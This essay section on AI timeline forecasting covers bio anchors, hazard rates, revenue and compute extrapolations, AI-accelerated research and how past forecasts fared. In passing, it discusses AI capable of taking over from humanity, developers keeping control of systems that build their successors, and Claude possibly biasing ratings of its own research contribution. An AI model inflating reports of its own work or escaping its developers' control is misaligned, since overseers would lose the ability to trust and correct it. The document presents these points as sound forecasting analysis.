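Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the number, so she used six quantities based on biology, called "biological anchors". One is the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Another is all the computation performed by animal nervous systems since neurons evolved. Three more are based on a neural network with about the processing power of a brain, and differ in how much experience the network needs before it's possible to tell whether a change has improved it. The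 last is based on a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

The table shows the medians and weights, as summarised by Epoch AI. The last two columns show when a training run would reach each median if growth started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Each column assumes a different constant rate of growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review, Cotra's model assumed growth of 3.6 times a year, and the real rate has been about 10.7 times.

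| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight | Reached at 3.6× a year | Reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short experience | 10³² | 15% | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2037 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium experience | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2040 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long experience | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2051 | 2037 |
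| More than any of these | | 10% | | |

Cotra then used three trends to convert the requirements into dates. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, but level off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. From these, Cotra estimated that transformative AI had an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

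The model therefore put 53% of its probability after 2050. The table shows that the anchors alone can't explain this, because if training runs kept growing 3.6 times a year, they would reach even the evolution median by 2051. Much of the late tail came from the assumption that growth would slow once spending and prices neared their limits. The rest came from the 10% set aside for requirements above all the anchors, and from the wide range around each median. Cotra thought the model gave too little probability to arrival by the later dates, since by then researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI that did not depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

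In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and lowered her probability of arrival after 2050 to 40%. Her more recent forecasts imply even earlier arrival. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, according to a summary of her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. Soon afterwards she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, also on Planned Obsolescence, that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

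Most of the assumptions behind the 2020 model held up. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, and progress has continued to come largely from bigger training runs. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow by about 30% a year but which grew by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and said that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image recognition study had used an easy one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three recent estimates for language models, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

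This correction accounts for most of the change in the date. In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and its median was 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into that version, and the median moved to 2030.

Critics had attacked other parts of the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make them irrelevant. That has not happened so far, and Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that has to plan over hours or days, barely changes the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research made a more damaging criticism when he pointed out that the model used single values for important growth rates where it should have used ranges. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical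 median, and the large probability Cotra gave to late dates rested on a growth rate she had hardly studied.

At the measured rate of growth, a training run would reach the median of every anchor by 2037. Transformative AI would then arrive late only if growth slows first, if it needs more computation than the anchors suggest, or if computation isn't enough.

### Hazard rates that follow growth

Effective compute can't keep growing tenfold every year. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. After six years it would cost about $244 billion, close to Cotra's limit of 1% of US GDP. After ten years it would cost over $9 trillion, almost a third of US GDP. Investors might pay more than 1% of GDP for AI that was already transforming the economy, but that would delay the slowdown by only a few years.

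Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build, so a company that can pay for more computing power may still have to wait for it. The supply of researchers is less of a problem over the next two decades. Davidson cites an estimate that the AI workforce was 200,000 in 2017. Growth of 11% a year would bring it to 1.6 million by 2037, which is possible, but to more than 100 million by 2077, which is hard to imagine.

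Few forecasters say when they expect the slowdown. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that growth in computing power would probably begin to slow around 2029.

In Davidson's trials model, slower growth in effective compute could lower the hazard rate. If every tenfold increase in effective compute has a 12% chance of producing transformative AI, the hazard rate is about 12% a year while effective compute grows tenfold a year. If growth slows to 1.8 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about four years, and the hazard rate falls to about 3% a year.

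With a constant hazard rate of 12% from 2027 to 2045, the survival probability at the end of those 19 years is

0.88¹⁹ = 9%

If the rate is 12% for the six years to 2032 and 3% for the next 13, it is

0.88⁶ × 0.97¹³ = 0.46 × 0.67 = 31%

Both forecasts have their median in 2032, but late arrival is more than three times as likely in the second. The next table shows how that probability changes with the date of the slowdown and the hazard rate after it.

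| Last year at 12% | Late tail if the rate falls to 6% | Falls to 3% | Falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| 2032 | 21% | 31% | 41% |
| 2036 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

The 12% is only an illustration, but real forecasts can have the same pattern. In 2022, Cotra gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These figures imply a hazard rate of about 6% a year from 2037 to 2040 and about 2% a year from 2041 to 2050.

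The strongest reason to doubt such a steep fall is that AI systems could do more of the research. The number of human researchers would then matter less, and algorithms might improve quickly even if computing power grew slowly. Adding this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023 moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In the example with a slowdown after 2032, the feedback might keep the later hazard rate at 6% instead of 3%, which would reduce the probability of late arrival from 31% to 21%. AI systems doing research would still need computing power for experiments and data for training. Davidson, now at Forethought, argued in September 2026 that data shortages would slow this feedback but not prevent it.

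If AI turns out to be good at AI research, transformative AI will probably arrive before the slowdown matters much. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2033, it is more likely that AI proved poor at research or that research proved hard to speed up. Because of this selection effect, the feedback should do more to raise the hazard rate in the next few years than to keep it high in the late 2030s.

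A different objection is that the hazard rate may depend less closely on computing power. If transformative AI requires a new idea, a small group with modest resources might find it, and the chance of this in any given year might hardly change when spending slows. The hazard rate would then be lower than 12% now but would fall less later.

### Updating when years pass without arrival

If 2032 ends without transformative AI, a forecaster who is certain of the 12% and 3% rates should raise the chance of late arrival from 31% to 67%, because only years at the 3% rate remain. A forecaster who is certain of a constant 12% rate should raise it from 9% to only 19%.

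Most forecasters are uncertain about the hazard rate, so they also learn about it from each year without arrival. Suppose a forecaster begins in 2027 with equal confidence in a constant rate of 12% and a constant rate of 3%. The chance of six years passing without arrival is 46% at the higher rate and 83% at the lower one. The forecaster's confidence in the lower rate should therefore rise from 50% to 0.83 ÷ (0.46 + 0.83), or 64%. The probability of late arrival rises from 32% to 50%, and the expected hazard rate for the coming year falls from 7.5% to 6.2%. The heavy tail in Davidson's method has the same cause, since each failure shifts confidence towards lower chances of success.

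A forecast should change more if it gave transformative AI a high probability of arriving in the years that have already passed. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6% given that AGI had not arrived by 2025. In Cotra's model, effective compute passed the median of the lifetime anchor in about 2024, so the absence of transformative AI is evidence against that anchor. It is very weak evidence against anchors that need thousands of times more computation than anyone has yet used.

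Forecasters can also watch how quickly AI is improving, which often matters more than the fact that transformative AI has not arrived yet. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. By August he had lowered these to 15% and 45%. He had thought very fast progress was quite possible that year, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. Half of the ten percentage points he removed from the years before 2029 went to the next four years, and half went to later dates. In 2026 he nearly doubled his estimate for the end of 2028 after AI became much better at large software tasks, as he explained for Redwood Research.

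Signs of slow progress should usually make a forecast wider as well as later. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project expects to become slightly more confident after another year of data if timelines look shorter or unchanged, but perhaps less confident if they look longer. Longer timelines extend into the years when inputs grow more slowly, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers a wider range of dates.

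## Arguments that transformative AI will take decades

In forecasts based on growth in computing power and other inputs, late arrival is likely only if that growth slows or if transformative AI needs much more than current methods can supply. Several researchers give reasons to expect one or the other. Some of these reasons concern capability, meaning what an AI system can do given the tools and access it needs, and others concern economic effect, meaning how much of the world's work people have handed over to AI.

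The difference between when AI becomes capable and when it changes the economy matters for alignment research, because AI that could take over from humanity counts as transformative even if few companies use it. If such a system exists in 2035 but offices, hospitals and factories need another twenty years to reorganise around it, alignment researchers will need their results by 2035, even though the economy won't change until 2055.

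### Extrapolating AI revenue

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He first estimates when annual AI revenue will match the wages now paid for jobs that can be done remotely. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and these jobs account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which implies about $30 trillion worldwide, but Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer remote jobs.

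He measures AI's current earnings by the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia, which publishes its results every quarter and sells to most of the industry. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. To reach $20 trillion, that figure must grow 200-fold, or double 7.6 times, which takes seven to eight years at one doubling a year.

Erdil does not expect growth to stay that fast. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by roughly $20 billion every quarter, and if it kept rising by that amount, the threshold would be centuries away. He thinks this is too pessimistic and prefers to assume that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 years and the third 2.04 years. The table applies this method to several rates of slowdown, starting from $100 billion in mid-2024.

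| Fall in growth rate per doubling | $20 trillion reached | $2 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 2028 |
| 10% | 2035 | 2029 |
| 20% | 2042 | 2031 |
| 30% | 2058 | 2033 |
| 50% (same dollar increase every year) | 2220s | 2043 |

Erdil writes that allowing for any slowdown leads to multi-decade timelines, but in the table a slowdown of 10% per doubling delays the date by less than four years. His median of about 2045 requires a slowdown of a little over 20% per doubling, and he offers no measurement that would distinguish 20% from 10%.

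The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful, because it assumes that AI will earn what people earned for the same work. Competition between AI companies should push prices well below that. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of today's wages, it would earn $2 trillion, and even Erdil's preferred slowdown would put the date at 2033. AI companies also keep part of what their customers pay, so Nvidia's revenue at full automation would be lower still. However, AI may earn a lot from work that nobody was paid to do before, so its revenue could pass the threshold while people still hold most remote jobs.

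AI companies' revenue has grown faster since Erdil wrote. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic, which grows faster than OpenAI, making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic starts with a fifth of the total and 6.75-fold when it starts with half, even though neither company has sped up. This effect ends once Anthropic has most of the revenue, and a few strong months are a poor guide to growth over a whole year.

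Rapid growth up to 2026 also doesn't rule out a later slowdown. Erdil cites the revenue of internet companies, which rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. It has doubled fewer than four times in the 25 years since, even before adjusting for inflation. Revenue therefore gives some support to the view that remote work will be automated late, but much less than Erdil's preferred curve suggests.

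### How much computing power AI workers would need

Erdil also estimates when there will be enough computing power for AI to replace remote workers. He expects AI systems at first to need at least as much computation as the brains of the people they replace. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil points out that they are only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online and writing a report. He relates this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is hardest to make computers match people at tasks the human brain evolved to do well. As AI moves on to those tasks, its advantage in speed and cost should shrink.

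If the price of computation keeps falling at its recent rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years. Erdil supposes that the world will then spend $10 trillion a year on computing power for AI:

3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 10²⁶ operations per second

If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴. The computing power available in 2045 would be about twelve times that. Erdil takes 2045 as a reasonable default date for when AI's work will overtake human work in economic importance, given that AI might use computation either better or worse than brains do.

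Erdil starts from 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, the combined computing power of all Nvidia data-centre chips at the end of 2024. Reaching 10²⁶ in 20 years requires growth of about 1.66-fold a year. At that rate, AI chips would match all human brains around 2040, five years before his date. But most people don't do remote work, and if a billion do, the chips would match their brains in late 2035. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year instead, it would match all human brains in 2033 and those of a billion remote workers around the start of 2031. A tenfold error in the estimate of one brain's computing power would move each date based on the slower rate by about four and a half years.

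Erdil supports the comparison with brains by calculating how much AI chips earned. In early 2025, the world had computing power equal to a few million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the AI industry took in a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 per chip, close to world output per person, and the figure had not risen since the release of ChatGPT. But developers' revenue grew 4.7-fold through 2025, so earnings per chip would have stayed flat only if computing power had grown about as fast. That would be much faster than the yearly doubling in chip revenue that Erdil considered unsustainable, so earnings per chip have probably risen.

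This estimate is for automating all remote work, a much larger task than doubling the rate of technological progress. By Erdil's own figures, the chips of 2024 already had the processing power of four million human brains, twenty times the estimated 200,000 people who worked in AI in 2017. Even once there are enough chips to run a very large AI research workforce, a shortage could limit AI's effect on the wider economy for years.

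### Can AI speed up its own research?

Many short timelines depend on AI automating AI research before most other work, and then improving its own algorithms on roughly the same chips. Erdil doubts this, partly because a researcher's job includes many messy tasks besides writing code and interpreting results, so it may be about as hard to automate as other remote work. Researchers also need computing power for experiments and data for training, and more thinking can't fully replace either. Many of the most important improvements seem to work only at large scale, so small experiments won't reveal them.

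Erdil calls these arguments "not very strong". He gives a 10% chance that, within the decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubles. He also did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy.

At Anthropic, that expectation already appears to be wrong. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent 11 weeks studying company data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute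 did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic's researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

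0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates the required increase at four- to ninefold, then raises it to about tenfold because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI lets them do about twelve times as much work.

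If Cotra is right, the limits Erdil described are real, but AI has still sped up research. Ten times as much labour has only doubled overall progress, and in the same simple model, algorithms would improve ten times as fast only with a hundred times as much labour. That model assumes that extra labour always helps, whereas Erdil claims that at some point it will stop helping unless experiments grow too. A twofold acceleration doesn't show where that point is. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

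The doubling figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also point out that the abilities that matter for AI research become harder to measure as they grow, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*.

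Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how far AI has taken over the company's research. Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to follow how much AI contributes to building its successors. In September, Campbell (2026) reported the main result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of different sizes. Claude, the company's AI model, investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI did. By this measure, Anthropic says, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work.

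By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. It did none of the work entirely on its own. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The tasks that still need people can therefore limit the overall speedup, although collaborating with Claude presumably makes many of them faster. Claude also rated its own contribution, which could have biased the ratings. Such bias would explain the 26% more easily than the steep rise since February, provided that Claude judged both months by the same standard.

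*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) as a major factor behind the company's growing capabilities and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

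Both accounts could be true. Kavukcuoglu described AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and this help may only have offset the growing difficulty of making new discoveries. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The safety report is better evidence about the overall pace because its purpose was to assess that pace, while the interview gave one executive's general impression.

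Overall, the evidence makes a long wait for AI R&D automation less likely than Erdil thought in April 2025, but it doesn't yet show that AI can take over the remaining work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which Epoch AI tested whether six models could do the organisation's jobs. It gave them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and concluded that they could not yet do those jobs.

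### Rare ideas

Toby Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, gave further reasons for slow progress in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin. One is that hill climbing, which means making small changes to current designs and keeping what works better, may not be enough to reach transformative AI. Researchers may also need rare creative ideas, such as connectionism (building intelligence from networks of simple connected units) or the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. Today's models may be able to do the hill climbing, but Ord thinks they have not shown they can produce such ideas.

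Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could discover a machine learning technique that improved performance as much as one recently invented by human researchers. For the human method, they chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which the agents had never seen and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

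The test covers only one invention, and most human researchers would probably fail it too with the same budget. But it involves the kind of work that AI would have to do to improve itself without people, and 15% is a poor result for models that do so well on software tasks.

The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. Ord was impressed when AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane, because the disproof connected two areas that nobody had known to be related. But he rates inventing a new branch of mathematics above proving a difficult theorem. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, nobody could state the questions it answers. Four months after the interview, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of experts had failed to do. But the problem dates from the nineteenth century, so the proof doesn't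 meet Ord's higher standard.

People can also find the missing idea themselves and leave the rest to AI, so needing a new idea makes the date more uncertain without ruling out an early one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that transformative AI needs such an idea, and a 4% chance each year of finding it. The chance that nobody finds it from 2027 to 2045 is then 0.96¹⁹, or 46%. This possibility alone adds 0.40 × 0.46, or 18 percentage points, to the probability that transformative AI arrives after 2045. So someone who thinks current methods will probably be enough can still give late arrival a substantial probability.

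### Experience that takes calendar time

Ord's other reason applies even if AI becomes extremely intelligent very soon. He compares a new superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for an entry-level job in any field but not ready to run a large company. A chief executive needs to know the company's culture, have the trust of colleagues and have seen how businesses fare in booms and recessions. Ord estimates that the system would need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

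AI systems can gain experience faster by sharing what they learn. A thousand copies working for two years would gain two thousand years of experience between them. They might also learn more from each example than people do, and practise in simulations. But as Ord points out, no number of copies can experience events that haven't happened yet, and the two thousand years would all come from the same two years of history. This limit matters most where results take years to appear, as with a corporate strategy or a treaty.

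This argument applies much less to AI research, where many experiments finish within hours or days, or to breaking into computer systems. An AI could therefore become very good at improving AI and at cyberattacks long before it was a reliable chief executive. Taking over from humanity might also require experience of politics or war, which could delay that ability somewhat. But the argument is mainly about how soon AI can do most senior jobs, and therefore about its economic effect.

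### Slow adoption by institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main delay will come from outside the AI companies. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both of these from adoption. To adopt AI, companies and governments have to change their procedures, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and establish that the products are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came only about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors.

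AI may spread faster than electricity did because it needs less new equipment. A company can start using a new model over the internet on the day of its release, and a system that can do a whole job may fit into an organisation much as a new employee does. The 4.7-fold growth in AI developers' revenue in 2025 suggests that many customers are not waiting decades to adopt the technology. Hospitals, courts and other institutions where mistakes can do serious harm will probably adopt it more slowly.

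AI companies are among the fastest adopters of AI. They need no regulator's approval to use their own models for research, and Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to delay the automation of AI R&D directly, but it could delay it indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for new chips. This economic feedback is central to Erdil's argument because he expects rapid progress to need a growing supply of chips and data from an economy that AI has already broadly automated.

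*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) names Narayanan among the sceptics who accept that AI is advancing rapidly. Williams is sympathetic to their case but argues that it shows at most that people who expect imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar concession in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI much stronger than today's would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon.

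Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect mass unemployment or a doubling in the pace of technological progress to come later than the AI capabilities they require, particularly in fields that depend on clinical trials or new factories. It is a much weaker reason to expect AI that could take over to arrive late. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an AI system has only the power that people give it, so cautious institutions can keep capable systems from becoming dangerous. That answer depends on every developer keeping control of its systems, including those it uses to build their successors.

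### Delay by policy, war or financial collapse

Transformative AI could also arrive late because people stop or obstruct its development. Forecasts that assume uninterrupted progress leave this out. The invented timeline from the start gives a 30% chance of late arrival and a 48% chance of arrival between 2031 and 2045. Suppose it also assumes no interruptions, and that there is a 10% chance of a worldwide moratorium starting in 2031 and lasting beyond 2045. A tenth of the 48% then moves past 2045, raising the chance of late arrival to about 35%. If the chance of such a moratorium is 25%, late arrival rises to 42%. A three-year interruption has a much smaller effect. Even if it were certain, it would push only the arrivals of 2043 to 2045 past 2045, adding six percentage points to the original 30%.

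Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence and thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one. He prefers it to a pause because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium stays in force until society decides to lift it. Many people object that neither country could check whether the other was complying. Ord replies that most of them have thought about verification for less than a day, and points to a similar problem in the Cold War, which the United States and the Soviet Union solved by cutting bombers in half and leaving the pieces on runways for each other's spy planes to see. Chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched reductions in computing power might make an AI agreement verifiable too. He adds that moral norms can change what people want to build, as they did with human cloning.

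A moratorium could also fail to delay transformative AI for decades. Ord acknowledges that companies might keep accumulating chips and be ready to race as soon as it ended. If governments lifted it in 2040, transformative AI might follow within a year or two. Restricting the few companies that make chipmaking equipment would reduce that risk. The chances of agreeing on a moratorium also depend on how quickly AI improves. Ord expects gradual progress to make the threat visible and agreement easier. Very rapid progress could leave no time to negotiate.

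So far, calls for a slowdown have not produced one. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei wrote this while METR was finding that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled. Chan and Huamani also report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

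Licensing would delay AI capabilities only if it applied early enough in development. A company that needs a licence to release a model can still use the model internally, and the unreleased models in METR's assessment were part of the evidence for acceleration. A release licence might therefore delay economic effects by months while capabilities continued to grow. Requiring a licence before a large training run could delay capabilities for as long as the regulator was willing to withhold it.

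A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, would cut off the supply of new chips, but existing ones would keep working. If better algorithms alone went on tripling effective compute each year, a tenfold increase would take about two years instead of one. In the earlier example, where each tenfold increase has a 12% chance of producing transformative AI, the chance per year would fall to about 6% for as long as the shortage lasted. It could fall further, because developers need computing power to find and test new algorithms. Governments at war might also give AI development more money and drop safety requirements, which would offset some of the delay.

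An investment collapse could have a longer effect, as the internet's slowdown after 2000 suggests. Leading developers have relied on investors to pay for computing power that their revenue could not yet cover, and in early 2025 OpenAI did not expect to generate more cash than it spent until 2029. If investors withdrew, the growth of training runs could slow several years sooner. In the earlier example, where the hazard rate drops from 12% to 3%, moving the slowdown from the end of 2032 to the end of 2029 raises the probability of late arrival from 31% to 42%. But investors are most likely to withdraw if AI disappoints them, and many forecasts already include disappointing progress in their probability of late arrival. Adding the full 11 percentage points to such a forecast would double-count some scenarios.

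## How past forecasts have fared against events

Nobody can yet check a forecast that transformative AI will arrive after 2045. But many people who give late dates have also forecast what AI would do within a year or two, and by late 2026 some of those short-term forecasts could be checked. If most of them erred in the same direction, the late dates may need revising. How much to revise them depends on how closely the short-term questions are related to transformative AI.

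### Eighteen months of AI progress

In October 2026, Todd compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public had expected. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

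Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP panel and predicted AI's scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

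METR's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. It stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began asking LEAP's panellists where it would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise that experts expected by the end of the year had already happened.

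Revenue also grew faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but their annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers will probably be too high.

Todd says he underestimated AI progress because of two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated all percentage points as equal. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved.

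### The mathematics forecast

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a famous open problem, and Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says the respondents had published at top AI venues. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, and Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 version concerned "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents estimated when solving one would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, which produced about 250 answers per task in 2023. The same division would have produced about 140 in 2024.

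In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of the Millennium problems. Gans's *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) describes an open letter from 25 Fields Medal winners worried about how the solution had come about. On 6 October, OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of other open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, recognised one of his favourite constructions in the solutions to two very different problems. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November.

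AI achieved the result about 28 years before the researchers' median date, but the median is only one point in a forecast. If the yearly chance were constant, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. Other forecasters had given similar odds. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 6% a year. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, although that question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

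Researchers seem to have regarded solving a Millennium problem as one of the last things AI would learn to do. Their combined forecast in 2023 put it in about 2050, three years after machines could do every task better than people, even though proving theorems is itself a task. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, computer scientists thought much the same twenty years ago, and even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium problem would be the time to panic. If they were right about how hard such problems are compared with other work, an AI solution to one should move the forecast dates for every later milestone much closer.

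The researchers surveyed in 2023 may have put the tasks in the wrong order. They expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house ten years before it could solve a Millennium problem, but electricians still wire houses. On the other questions that Todd scored, AI was ahead of the forecasts by months or a few years. The mathematics result is therefore better evidence that researchers misjudged mathematics than that all their dates are decades too late.

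### Forecasts that were right or too early

Some forecasters got the benchmark results about right. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes an AI Digest survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard about it on X or through the AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected machines that could do every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the results, as scored by Epoch AI.

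| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
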